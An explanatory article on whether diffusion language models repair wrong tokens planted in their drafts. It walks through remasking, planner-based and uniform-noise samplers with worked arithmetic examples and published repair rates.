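# Do diffusion language models undo errors planted in their drafts? Evidence from remasking and self-correcting samplers

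## How diffusion language models write text, and what a planted error can test

A diffusion language model writes a whole stretch of text together and revises it over several passes. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they add one token (a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark) at a time, from left to right, and cannot change earlier tokens. A diffusion model starts from a stretch of noise, predicts a token for every position, keeps some of those predictions and runs again on the result. Later passes can use the text on both sides of a gap, and some decoding rules also let them replace tokens written in earlier passes.

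If a wrong token gets into the unfinished text, later passes might remove it, build on it or work around it. Researchers test this by planting a wrong token and letting the model continue. Published repair rates range from under 10% to over 70%, so no single rate describes diffusion models in general. The rate depends largely on the kind of error, the text around it and whether the decoding rule allows a change at all.

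### A short sum in four steps

Suppose the prompt is "Ana buys 2 bags of 3 apples and picks 1 more; how many apples does Ana have?" The model writes its answer in a fixed-length canvas of twelve positions, which it fills in and passes from one step to the next. The contents of the canvas at any step before the last are a draft. At the start, every position holds the blank token [MASK], shown here as □.

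Each denoising step starts with a forward pass, in which the neural network reads the prompt and the canvas once and produces, for every position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The sampler, a rule outside the network, then updates the canvas. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a simple rule for their model LLaDA, in which the sampler takes the most likely token at each blank, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, and turns the rest back into blanks. A committed token is one that the sampler has written into the canvas, where later steps read it as context. With four steps for twelve positions, the sampler commits three tokens per step.

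| After step | Canvas |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ × □ = □ □ □ □ □ □ □ . |
| 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 □ □ □ □ □ □ . |
| 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 , 6 + □ □ □ . |
| 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 , 6 + 1 = 7 . |

The order in this example is invented, but a diffusion model could plausibly write the full stop before the digits. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tracked a diffusion model writing code and found that it tended to settle the core loop of a function before the variables and comments that come earlier in the text.

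At step two, the network commits the digits 2, 3 and 6 together. It predicted each from the draft left by step one, so the 6 is based on the prompt, not on a committed 2 and 3. Tokens predicted in the same pass cannot depend on one another, which Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists as a source of local inconsistencies. A model could commit "2 × 3 = 8" this way even if no experimenter planted the error. Committing fewer tokens per pass reduces the risk but takes more computation. In *Finish First, Perfect Later*, Tian, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried budgets from 4 steps (64 tokens per pass) to 256 steps (one token per pass) for a 256-token answer.

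Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean turning the weaker predictions back into blanks. This leaves LLaDA's committed tokens unchanged because, as *MDPO* (2025) points out, LLaDA scores only positions that were blank when the pass began. The LLaDA pseudocode copies each committed token forward with a confidence of 1, so it never ranks among the weakest. The kind of remasking that matters for repair turns a committed token back into a blank, so that the network predicts it again. Plain LLaDA sampling never does this, and according to Tian and colleagues, neither does Dream, the other widely used open model of this type.

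The sampler does the freezing, though, not the network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Revise, Don't Freeze* that each forward pass also produces predictions at positions that already hold a token. The standard sampler discards these predictions. After step two, the network might well give "8" a high probability where the canvas has "6", or the reverse, and the finished text would not show it.

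### Two kinds of noise and three models

To train a network with masked noise, developers replace a random share of the tokens in each text with blanks, and the network learns to predict the missing tokens. Because the blanks mark exactly where the noise is, the network gets no direct practice in correcting visible tokens.

Uniform noise instead replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Nothing marks the replaced positions, so the network has to learn from context which tokens to keep and which to change.

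Three models account for most of the experiments. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch with masked noise on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Dream 7B*) also uses masked noise, but its developers started from the weights of an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it further on 580 billion tokens. Its training therefore includes much more ordinary left-to-right text than the 580 billion figure suggests.

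DiffusionGemma is a newer model that uses uniform noise instead of masks, so its canvas of 256 positions starts as random tokens. Google DeepMind made it from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time. At each step, the sampler accepts the tokens the network predicts with the most certainty and fills the other positions with new random ones. The process takes about 12 steps on average and at most 48. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents uniform noise as the remedy for a limitation of masked models, in which a filled blank stays filled even if the text around it changes. In DiffusionGemma, any token on the current canvas can change until the canvas is finished. After that, its text is fixed and becomes part of the prompt for the next canvas.

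### What passes from one step to the next

A planted error makes a clean test because little information passes between steps. In a plain LLaDA-style sampler, the network takes only the prompt and the current draft, including its blanks, as input. It doesn't need the step number because, as Nie and colleagues explain, the right prediction for a blank depends only on the visible tokens. Only the sampler uses the step number, to work out how many positions should stay filled. The sampler discards everything else from the previous pass, including the rejected predictions and all the probabilities. If it always takes the most likely token, two runs that reach the same draft at the same step must finish identically.

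So an experimenter who edits the canvas is editing the only thing that later steps receive from earlier ones. If the experimenter changes the 6 to an 8 after step two, no hidden copy of the 6 remains. If a 6 then returns in that position, the network has computed it again from the prompt and "2 × 3 =".

DiffusionGemma passes a self-conditioning signal from one pass to the next, along with the canvas. After each pass, it averages the token vectors at every position, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and feeds the averages into the next pass. If an experimenter overwrites the 6 on the canvas but leaves this signal unchanged, a strong hint of the 6 remains, and the model could restore the 6 by doing little more than copying it. The hint would also be fairly easy to read. Engels and colleagues cut the signal down to the eight most likely tokens per position and found no loss on their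 benchmarks. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, most of those left were guesses at the final text, either at that position or close by. For a test like the one on LLaDA, the experimenter would have to edit both the canvas and the signal.

*MDPO* proposes a sampler that records the highest confidence each position has reached so far and uses this record to choose what to remask. Unless the experimenter resets the record, a planted token would start with the record of the token it replaced.

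### A wrong digit at step two

Researchers can also study revision by watching a model write without intervening. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. By step four, the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In other cases, it locked in an early wrong answer. The first example shows that revision happens, but not how the wrong 9 affected the rest of the text while it was there, because there is no matching run without it. Experimenters who plant an error know the original token and when it changed, and they can continue the same draft without the error as a control.

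In the apples example, the experimenter replaces the 6 with an 8 after step two, so step three begins from "2 × 3 = 8", six blanks and a full stop. The table shows ways the run can end.

| Fate of the planted 8 | Finished canvas |
|---|---|
| Restored | 2 × 3 = 6 , 6 + 1 = 7 . |
| Replaced by a third token | 2 × 3 = 5 , 6 + 1 = 7 . |
| Left in place and propagated | 2 × 3 = 8 , 8 + 1 = 9 . |
| Left in place and ignored | 2 × 3 = 8 , 6 + 1 = 7 . |
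| Propagated, then restored | 2 × 3 = 6 , 8 + 1 = 9 . |

Plain LLaDA sampling can't change the planted 8, so it can't be used to measure repair. It is quite good for measuring whether later steps depend on the 8. If the answer becomes 9, later steps computed it using the planted token. If the answer stays 7, they got it some other way, most likely directly from the prompt.

The last row needs a sampler that can overwrite a visible token. At step three, the network reads the 8 and the sampler commits ", 8 +". At step four, the network predicts a 6 after "2 × 3 =" and the sampler restores it. But the same pass also fills the final blanks, using a canvas that still has 8 in both places, and produces 9. The planted error is gone, but the second 8 and the 9 that follows from it remain. A further step might correct those too, if the sampler allows one.

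In *TIPS*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in LLaDA. They added a planner, a small network that chooses which positions to fill and which committed tokens to remask. In one version, the model fills a 256-token canvas as two blocks, one after the other. Three quarters of the way through the first block, they replaced one committed token with a random one. The model restored 76.5% of these tokens exactly. But answer accuracy fell 3.2 percentage points below the clean control, and more of the untouched tokens ended up different from the original response (0.30%, against 0.14% in the control). These are averages over 1,095 problems, so they don't show how often the error spoiled the answer in a run that restored the token. They do show that errors can do harm even when the restoration rate is high.

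### Scoring the outcome

Suppose a sampler that can revise, and that picks tokens with some randomness, runs ten times from the edited draft. Three runs restore the 6 and end with the answer 7. One restores the 6 too late and ends with 9. One changes the 8 to a 5 and still ends with 7. Of the five that keep the 8, three end with 9 and two with 7. All ten clean controls end in the original sentence.

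| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration rate | Planted errors that end as exactly the original token | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Touch rate | Planted errors altered at all | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Preservation rate | Wrong visible tokens that the network predicts again | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Drift at untouched positions | Other tokens that differ from the clean control | 8 of 110 (7%) |
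| Change in answer accuracy | Share of correct answers, minus the control's share | 60% − 100% = −40 points |

The restoration rate is a strict measure. If a run had replaced the 8 with "six", the sum would be right, but the change would still count as a failure. The touch rate is less informative, since changing the 8 to a 5 counts the same as changing it to a 6. The two rates can differ widely. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) reports a test in which a model changed all five random tokens planted in each passage, a touch rate of 100%, and restored 69.4% of them. It replaced the rest with tokens that were neither the original nor the planted one.

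Preservation strictly describes the network's predictions, so the figure in the table assumes that they match the finished text. A sampler that freezes its tokens would leave all ten 8s in place even if the network predicted 6 every time. Yu and colleagues examined the predictions at positions where LLaDA had committed a wrong token of its own. The network predicted the same wrong token again in 70.1% of cases, the correct one in 9.2%, and some other token in the remaining 21% or so. The 9.2% does not contradict the 76.5% that Zhang and colleagues found for random substitutes, because a random token usually clashes with its surroundings, whereas the model had already assigned a high probability to the wrong tokens it chose.

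Drift depends heavily on which positions the researcher counts. The 7% figure covers all eleven other positions, two of which (the second 6 and the 7) changed in each of the four runs that gave the answer 9. Zhang and colleagues count only tokens that were already visible when the error was planted. In the apple sum, those are "2", "×", "3", "=" and the full stop. None of them changed, so drift by their definition would be zero even though four in ten answers were wrong. Their measure detects damage to existing text but misses errors in text the model fills in later.

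Answer accuracy catches those errors as long as it is compared with the clean control rather than a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues planted errors only in drafts of responses that had reached the correct answer, yet 1.7% of the clean continuations in the first-block test reached a wrong one. Accuracy also misses mistakes that don't affect the final answer, so a run that ends "2 × 3 = 8 , 6 + 1 = 7" is marked correct.

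## In theory: which errors remasking and planner-guided samplers can undo

If an 8 is planted in a draft, plain LLaDA sampling leaves it in place whatever the network predicts there. This follows from the mathematics of masked noise, which also limits how often a sampler can remask visible tokens. Samplers that allow remasking differ mainly in how they pick the tokens, and this largely determines which planted errors they can undo. Some pick at random, some use the network's own probabilities, and some use a score trained for the purpose.

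### Why a committed token stays put

Masked noise turns tokens into blanks, but never turns a blank back into a token or one token into another. Suppose the schedule makes a share α of the positions visible before a denoising step and a larger share β visible after it. The step reverses the noise, so for each position the sampler needs the posterior, which is the probability distribution over what was there at the cleaner level β, given what is there at the noisier level α.

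For a visible position, the posterior puts all its probability on the current token, because noise cannot create a token and so any token visible at level α was already there at level β. For a blank, there is a probability of (β − α)/(1 − α) that the noise removed its token between the two levels, in which case the sampler fills it with a prediction. Otherwise it was already blank at level β and stays blank. In step three of the apples sum, the visible share rises from 6 of 12 positions to 9 of 12, so each blank has a 50% chance of being filled and each visible token has a 100% chance of staying.

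*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls a masked diffusion sampler's inability to revise visible tokens the "failure to remask" property. The sampler's derivation assumes that every visible token is correct. That holds in training, where the noise only masks tokens, but not in generation, where the network makes mistakes. *Think While You Generate* (Liu, Nam and colleagues, 2024) describes masked diffusion as having a fixed planner that treats every mask as noise and every visible token as clean data, which is optimal only if the network never errs. Such a sampler has a restoration rate of zero whatever the network predicts, because it never revises visible tokens.

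### Reopening tokens at random

Wang and colleagues' sampler, ReMDM, adds one number to the process: σ, the probability that a visible token turns back into a blank in a given step. On its own, this would put the canvas behind schedule, so the sampler has to fill blanks a little faster to compensate. Of the share α that was visible, (1 − σ)α stays visible. To reach β, the sampler must fill β − (1 − σ)α of the canvas, and it has 1 − α in blanks to do it with. That gives the whole update:

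| Position before the step | Chance that it is visible afterwards | Chance that it is blank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1 − σ | σ |
| Blank | (β − (1 − σ)α) / (1 − α) | (1 − β − σα) / (1 − α) |

Setting σ to zero gives the plain sampler. Because the probability in the bottom right entry can't be negative, σ can be at most (1 − β)/α, and never more than 1. This means the sampler can't reopen more positions than the schedule leaves blank after the step. In step three of the apples sum, the bound is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. In the final step, β is 1 and the bound is zero, so an error planted just before that step is permanent.

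The update keeps the share of visible tokens on schedule for any permitted σ. After a step, tokens that stayed contribute (1 − σ)α and newly filled blanks contribute β − (1 − σ)α, which add up to β. Since every run starts from an all-blank canvas, by induction each position is as likely to be visible at each step as under the plain sampler. Wang and colleagues state this in a theorem as the preservation of the marginals, meaning the distribution of each position at each noise level, given the true text. The network therefore keeps receiving drafts with the same proportions of blanks as in training, so ReMDM can run on an existing model without retraining.

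The theorem doesn't show that remasking repairs errors. It describes a fixed true text in which every visible token is correct, so remasking only removes correct tokens and puts them back. Any repair comes from the network predicting better the second time, usually because more of the text is visible.

Wang and colleagues propose several ways to set σ. The capped schedule uses a small constant, or the upper bound where that is lower. The rescaled schedule uses a fixed fraction of the bound. If the canvas fills at a steady rate, the bound is 1 throughout the first half of the run, so a fraction of 0.9 would reopen 90% of the visible tokens at every step during that half. Either schedule can run for only part of the process. The "switch" variant starts remasking at a chosen time. The "loop" variant first fills most of the canvas without remasking, then holds the visible share constant while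 it reopens and refills tokens, and finally fills whatever is still blank.

These schedules treat right and wrong tokens alike, but the confidence-based schedule reopens doubtful tokens more often. It stores the probability ψ that each token had when the sampler committed it, and gives the token a weight proportional to exp(−ψ). The effect is fairly mild because ψ lies between 0 and 1. No token can reopen more than about 2.7 times as often as another, and a token committed at 99% still reopens about half as often as one committed at 30%. The weights also sum to 1 over the canvas, so σ is the expected number of tokens reopened per step rather than each token's chance of reopening.

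This schedule gives a confident error some protection because its stored probability is high. If an experimenter replaces a 6 with an 8, the 8 keeps the 6's score unless the experimenter resets it, as with the confidence record in *MDPO*. The score goes out of date even when no error is planted. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares relying on it to judging a Sudoku cell by the board as it stood when the cell was filled, although later entries may have made the digit impossible.

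### How much repair comes from chance

Random reopening can restore the original tokens at some planted errors without detecting any. Suppose each token has a 0.02 chance of reopening at each step, which is the cap on σ that Wang and colleagues use for long runs. Over 50 steps, the chance that a token never reopens is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of reopening at least once, whether it is right or wrong. If 70% of refills give the original token (an assumed figure), then 0.64 × 0.70, or about 45% of planted errors, are corrected.

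This ignores the possibility of reopening a position more than once, but repeats wouldn't change the result if every refill had the same 70% chance, because only the last refill remains in the finished text.

An error planted later is less likely to be undone. With 25 steps left instead of 50, only 40% of tokens reopen and the restoration rate falls to 28%. In the forward-backward corrector, an older method that Wang and colleagues show to be a special case of ReMDM, σ is (β − α)/α, the increase in the visible share divided by the share already visible. With many small steps, an error planted when half the canvas is full therefore has about a 50% chance of reopening, however many steps the run takes. In Wang and colleagues' longest runs, which use thousands of steps, almost every early token reopens at some point, so the restoration rate is close to the refill rate.

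Random reopening can also change correct tokens. If reopened correct tokens came back unchanged only 70% of the time, 19% of all correct tokens would end up wrong. The actual return rate is probably much higher. In the trained sampler that Zhang and colleagues tested, between 91.5% and 98.2% of remasked tokens came back unchanged, depending on the settings. At a 95% return rate, about 3% of correct tokens would change over the 50 steps. If the network also predicted the original token 95% of the time when it reopened a planted error, 60% of planted errors would be restored to the original.

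A high return rate helps repair a random planted token, because the network would usually choose the original again, but it hinders repair when the network made the error itself, because the same wrong token is likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues' figures mix right and wrong tokens, so they don't measure how often this happens. The draft can also change before the error is remasked. Once it reads "2 × 3 = 8 , 8 +", blanking the first 8 leaves the second visible, which makes a refill of 6 less likely.

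A restoration rate of 45% is therefore not evidence of error detection unless the experimenter also knows how often tokens reopen. If the sampler detects errors, planted tokens should reopen more often than untouched ones in the same draft. Repair without detection can still be useful. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) presents a sampler that works this way, repeatedly blanking random positions and refilling them. The paper analyses the process as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before, to study how repeated rounds can improve a text even when the network is imperfect.

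### Path Planning: keeping the highest-scoring positions

A planner replaces the random choice with a score. In Path Planning, or P2, Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025), in *Path Planning for Diffusion Language Model Sampling*, make every position compete for a place on the visible canvas at every step:

1. The network reads the draft and proposes a token for every position, including those that already have one.
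2. The planner scores every position.
3. The sampler selects the highest-scoring positions, as many as the schedule wants visible after the step. In step three of the apples sum, that is nine of twelve.
4. Blanks among the selected positions receive their proposed tokens, and visible tokens among them stay as they are. Every other position becomes or remains blank.

The sampler remasks a visible token only if enough other positions score higher. A parameter called η multiplies the scores of the blanks. *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training* (2025) explains that raising η causes more visible tokens to be remasked. When η is zero, blanks can't displace visible tokens, so the sampler never remasks. Peng and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on their language tasks and reported the best for each, so "P2" doesn't refer to a single remasking rate.

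The simplest version, which Peng and colleagues call self-planning, uses the network's own probabilities as scores, so it needs no extra network. *ReMaRL* (2026) sets out the greedy form, in which the score at a filled position is the probability of the newly proposed token, which may differ from the token already there. If the network confidently proposes 6 where the canvas has an 8, the position gets a high score, the sampler selects it, and step four leaves the 8 unchanged. The table compares this with a planner that scores the visible token, and assumes that a position needs a score of 0.6 to be among the top nine.

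| Network's probabilities at the planted 8 | Scoring the new proposal | Scoring the visible token |
|---|---|---|
| 6: 90%, 8: 5% | 0.90, so the 8 stays | 0.05, so the 8 reopens |
| 6: 45%, 8: 40% | 0.45, so the 8 reopens | 0.40, so the 8 reopens |
| 8: 90%, 6: 5% | 0.90, so the 8 stays | 0.90, so the 8 stays |

The greedy self-planner flags positions where the network gives no token a high probability. It therefore misses both the usual confident error, where the network gives the wrong token a high probability (bottom row), and an error where the network gives the correct token a high probability but the draft shows a different one (top row). Scoring the visible token fixes only the second problem.

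*Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) offers three tests that need no training and apply directly to the visible token. The first remasks a token if its current probability falls below a threshold, the second if the network predicts a different token strongly enough, and the third if the token's probability drops from one step to the next. The first two would catch errors in the top row of the table but miss those in the bottom row. The third could catch an error that looked fine at first if later text makes it less likely.

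All these tests use the network's predictions at visible positions, which masked training never scored. Peng and colleagues call it surprising that these predictions are informative at all. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models*, tested whether they are informative in a model that handles both images and text. They masked some of the tokens in captioned images, swapped some of the others and averaged the results over 2,000 samples. The model gave the swapped tokens much lower probabilities than the correct ones. After step 32 of 64, adding up evidence from several steps identified the swapped tokens better than using a single step. But the swaps were artificial, and the model may well be worse at detecting its own mistakes, because it gave them enough probability to generate them.

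P2 can also take its scores from another network. One version uses BERT, an older language model that was trained to fill blanks and undo a small number of random substitutions. BERT takes the draft with the proposals filled in and scores how well each visible token fits. It can give a low score to an error that the main network considers probable.

In a third version, Peng and colleagues train the planner to predict whether each proposed token matches the true text. They train it on blank positions as well as visible ones because the visible tokens in the training drafts are always right, so they include no mistakes to learn from. They prove that the ideal planner keeps a visible token according to how probable that token is in real text, given the other visible tokens. The proof assumes that the proposal at a visible position is the token already there, so the ideal planner, unlike the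 greedy version, would not protect the 8 in the top row.

### Planned denoising: estimating which tokens are noise

Liu and colleagues' method, Discrete Diffusion with Planned Denoising, is designed for uniform noise, where a wrong token looks like any other. It splits the probability of changing a token into two parts. A planner network estimates the probability that the token is noise, and a denoiser network estimates the probability of each replacement if it is. At each step, the sampler picks a position, favouring those the planner rates most likely to be noise, and the denoiser supplies a new token. This takes two forward passes per step instead of one.

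To train the planner, Liu and colleagues replace random tokens in real text and have it classify each position as noise or data. The denoiser's confidence in a token doesn't affect this classification, at least when the two networks are separate. But most random replacements are absurd in context, so a plausible wrong token resembles data. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the size they use for web text, half the draft is noise, and the planner can tell exactly which other tokens are clean. If the context gives a token a 1% chance of being right, then by their formula an ideal planner assigns only a 0.2% probability that it is noise, because a random replacement would rarely be that particular token. The noise probability reaches 95% only when the context gives the token about a one-in-a-million chance. After "2 × 3 =", the planner would almost certainly flag a random word, but it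 would flag a wrong digit only if it had learned the arithmetic extremely well.

The method from Liu and colleagues has an advantage with late errors because it determines when to stop from the planner's estimates. If the planner still estimates that 10% of the tokens are noise at the scheduled end, the sampler treats the process as 90% complete and continues, up to a maximum number of steps. ReMDM and P2 both fill every remaining masked position in the last step and can't reopen any position afterward.

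### PRISM: the probability of a token once it is hidden

Kim and colleagues define the quality of a visible token as the probability that real text would have that token there, given the draft with that position blanked. In "I eat a apple strudel", "a" has low quality because real text almost always has "an" or "the" before "apple". A suitable word can also score low if many others would fit, as "school" does after "I □ to". Kim and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because the replacement can be just as good.

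One could compute this by blanking each visible token in turn and rerunning the network, but that takes a forward pass per token. PRISM instead adds a small output layer (a "head") that estimates the quality of every visible token in the same pass as the ordinary predictions. To train the head, PRISM blanks random tokens in a real text, has the model fill one of the blanks, and labels the result 1 if it matches the true token and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, it fills several blanks at once to get more examples from each pass.

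To prove that this works, suppose that in real text, 1 in 500 passages that match "2 × 3 = □" and the rest of the draft has an 8 in the blank. Then when the model fills in an 8 there, the label averages 1/500, or 0.002. The training loss, binary cross-entropy, is lowest when the output equals the average label, so the ideal head gives the 8 a score of 0.002. The same argument holds for any token and any draft. It doesn't depend on how good the model is, because a model that fills in 8 too often only produces more examples of 8, with the same average label.

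In principle, then, PRISM can flag an error that the model is confident about. But the guarantee holds only at the minimum of the loss with unlimited data, which a real head may not reach. Kim and colleagues found that a trained head's scores closely matched the probabilities the model gave the same tokens after they were blanked. This suggests that the head mostly flags tokens to which the model would assign low probability if they were hidden. It would probably give a high score to a wrong token that the model would confidently choose again. Tokens that the model almost never proposes are also rare in the head's training, which could matter for random planted errors, although these are usually easy to spot.

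The score is also conditioned on the rest of the draft, including any errors in it. If the draft reads "2 × 3 = 8 , 8 + 1 = 9", the later 8 makes the first 8 more likely. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot fully capture global errors such as faulty reasoning. It does better on errors that clash with nearby text. On one Sudoku board with three wrong digits, the head gave all three low scores and nearly every other cell about 0.99. With LLaDA on a set of 164 programming problems, PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors.

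### RemeDi and PURL: training on wrong visible tokens

*Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RemeDi, a model with two connected stacks of network layers. One predicts tokens and the other gives every position a confidence score. As in P2, the sampler ranks all positions together, keeps as many as the schedule allows and masks the rest. Unlike P2, RemeDi learns to score positions by training on drafts that contain mistakes.

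Huang and colleagues build these drafts by blanking some tokens and replacing some of the others with random ones. When half the positions are blank, they replace a tenth of the remaining tokens. The confidence target is 1 for an intact token and 0 for a replaced one. For a blank, it is the probability the network currently gives the true token. A high token probability therefore can't directly raise the confidence target for a wrong visible token. But the wrong tokens in this stage are random, so the training provides little information about plausible mistakes.

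A second training stage partly fills that gap. The model generates whole answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the runs that end well, for example with the right answer to a maths problem. The drafts in these runs contain the model's own errors, including ones it made with high confidence, and reopening a harmful error can raise the reward. But the reward is for the whole run, and nothing identifies which token was wrong.

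*When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) separates the decisions further with a framework called PURL. RemeDi and P2 use one ranking to decide what to fill and what to reopen, so they can reopen a visible token simply because many blanks have become easy to fill. In PURL, an edit planner selects visible tokens to replace, an unmask planner selects blanks to fill, and each has its own budget. Zheng and colleagues prove that the probability of a step is the product of three terms, for where to edit, where to unmask and what to write, so the training loss splits into three parts that can be optimized together. This result shows how to train the decisions but does not guarantee that an edit improves the text.

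PURL replaces a selected token directly, without blanking it first. If the network predicts the same token again, nothing changes. PURL also predicts edits and fills in the same pass, so when it restores a 6, the blanks filled alongside it can still reflect the error.

The edit planner's training addresses confident errors more directly than training on random replacements does. Zheng and colleagues take a partly blanked real text and replace a few visible tokens with wrong ones drawn from the model's own predictions, so the planner is trained on mistakes the model is likely to make. They also train the token predictor to correct these errors and leave the correct tokens around them unchanged. The labels mark any departure from the original text as an error, even a good synonym.

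Even so, the replacements go into a text whose other visible tokens are correct. The planner might be trained on "2 × 3 = 8 , 6 + 1 = 7", where the second 6 shows that the 8 is wrong. It would rarely, if ever, be trained on "2 × 3 = 8 , 8 + 1 = 9", because no part of the training draft is written in response to the error.

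## In theory: how uniform-noise and token-editing models replace a visible token

A sampler that blanks doubtful tokens corrects each one in two steps, first blanking it and then filling the blank. A model trained with uniform noise can replace a visible token directly. To do this, the network has to estimate how likely each visible token is to be noise, so it tends to repair random errors and leave plausible ones alone.

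### The probability that a visible token is genuine

Uniform noise keeps each token of a training text with probability a, independently of the others, and otherwise replaces it with a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of K tokens. Replaced tokens aren't marked, so any visible token might be noise. Utpala, Lai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* that a clash between a token and its context doesn't show which is wrong, because the noise may have replaced either the token or one of its neighbours.

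Suppose a position holds the token v, and c is everything else on the canvas. Let p(v|c) be the probability that the true text has v there, given c. The token can have got there in two ways:

- The true token is v and the noise kept it, which has probability a × p(v|c).
- The noise replaced the true token and happened to draw v, which has probability (1 − a)/K.

The probability that v is genuine is the first divided by the sum of both:

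P(genuine) = a × p(v|c) / (a × p(v|c) + (1 − a)/K)

A token is "genuine" if the noise did not replace it. A replacement can still match the true token by chance, but with a large vocabulary this is rare enough to ignore.

If a = 0.95 and K = 50,000, the noise produces any particular token with probability 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. Noise is the better explanation for a token only if the context makes that token less likely than one in a million.

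| Visible token | Probability given the context | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A random word in the middle of a sum | 0.00000001 | 0.9% |
| A token at the break-even point | 0.00000105 | 50% |
| An 8 after "2 × 3 =", if 1 in 500 real texts has it | 0.002 | 99.95% |
| A plausible wrong word | 0.2 | 99.9995% |

An ideal PRISM head outputs p(v|c) itself, so it would give the 8 in the third row a score of 0.002. The uniform-noise formula compares the same 0.002 with a one-in-a-million chance that noise produced the 8, which makes the 8 almost certainly genuine.

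The estimate also determines what the network predicts in place of v. The network should give any other token its probability given the context, multiplied by the chance that v is noise. If the context gives 6 a 90% chance and the canvas shows a random word, the network should give 6 a probability of about 89%. Suppose an experimenter changes "Tuesday" to "Monday" in a sentence where the context gives Tuesday 70% and Monday 20%. Monday has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of being noise, so the network should give Tuesday about 4 chances in a million. If the sampler had blanked the position first, the network would have restored Tuesday 70% of the time.

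Theory therefore predicts that a uniform-noise model will repair random errors and leave plausible ones in place. In its training texts, a token that fits its context is almost always the original, but when the model generates text, its own mistakes usually fit too.

### How other errors and timing change the estimate

The context c may also contain errors. In "2 × 3 = 8 , 8 + 1 = 9", three tokens are wrong, and they support one another. Utpala and colleagues also derive the formula for several positions together. With the numbers above, each extra token treated as noise lowers the odds of noise by a factor of 950,000, so three tokens lower them by a factor of almost 10^18. For noise to be the better explanation, these three wrong tokens would have to appear together in fewer than about one in 10^18 real texts that match the other eight tokens. People make arithmetic slips far more often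 than that, so an error that has propagated is much harder to remove than the same error planted alone.

Timing matters because a rises as the text gets cleaner. At a = 0.999, the random word in the first row has a 33% chance of being genuine, up from 0.9%, so the model is less likely to replace even an odd token when the text is nearly finished.

An exact sampler also removes noise gradually. When the kept share rises from 95% to 96%, the sampler removes about a fifth of the remaining noise, and a token that the context almost rules out still has a 79% chance of surviving that step. Later predictions can use that token until it is replaced. In the last step, which raises the kept share to 100%, the sampler keeps each token with exactly the probability that it is genuine.

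Utpala and colleagues tested how well a real network with 170 million parameters makes this estimate. Given one kept and one replaced token, its estimate was higher for the kept one at least 96% of the time. They then let the network run two of its layers repeatedly on the same canvas. Between 93% and 94% of the resulting improvement came from better guesses at what the replaced tokens had been, and little from detecting them. Even a small model can evidently spot random noise easily, but every replacement in this test was random, so it doesn't show how the network handles plausible errors.

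### Mixing blanks with random tokens

Hybrid noise blanks some tokens and replaces others with random ones. The network learns to fill in the blanks and not to assume that visible tokens are correct, as BERT did. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general version, GIDD, in which the mixture can change over the course of the noising. In the paper's example, a text is 40% blank, 40% intact and 20% random halfway through.

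The formula still applies if a is the share of visible tokens that are genuine. In their example, that share is 40 out of 60, or two thirds, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the break-even point moves to one in 100,000. This is stricter than one in a million, but "Monday" still passes easily.

SCDD, the model in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, sets the share of blanks separately from the share of visible tokens that are genuine, whereas GIDD ties the two kinds of noise together. In GIDD's noising process a blank can turn into a random token, so the reverse process can turn a visible token back into a blank. SCDD's noising process never changes a blank, so its sampler corrects a visible token in one step, without ever remasking it. The paper argues that this can make SCDD twice as efficient as correction by remasking, which would matter most when there are few sampling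 steps.

The saving applies only to tokens that the network already rates as likely noise. GIDD's remasking uses the same probabilities, so it would rarely mask a plausible error either. The test in which SCDD changed all five planted tokens in each passage used random tokens, so it supports the prediction that random errors are replaced but doesn't test whether plausible ones usually remain.

### LLaDA2.1: replacing a token when another passes a threshold

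LLaDA2.1 starts from blanks but can also edit visible tokens. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the sampler two probability thresholds. The sampler fills a blank if the probability of the network's top prediction exceeds the filling threshold. It overwrites a visible token if the top prediction is a different token and its probability exceeds the editing threshold. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) lists the official settings for the model's slower "Quality" mode as 0.7 for filling and 0.5 for editing, in blocks of 32 tokens.

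| Network's probabilities at the planted 8 | Result with an editing threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 6: 90%, 8: 5% | 6 replaces the 8 |
| 6: 45%, 8: 40% | The 8 stays |
| 6: 40%, "six": 40%, 8: 10% | The 8 stays |
| 8: 90%, 6: 5% | The 8 stays |

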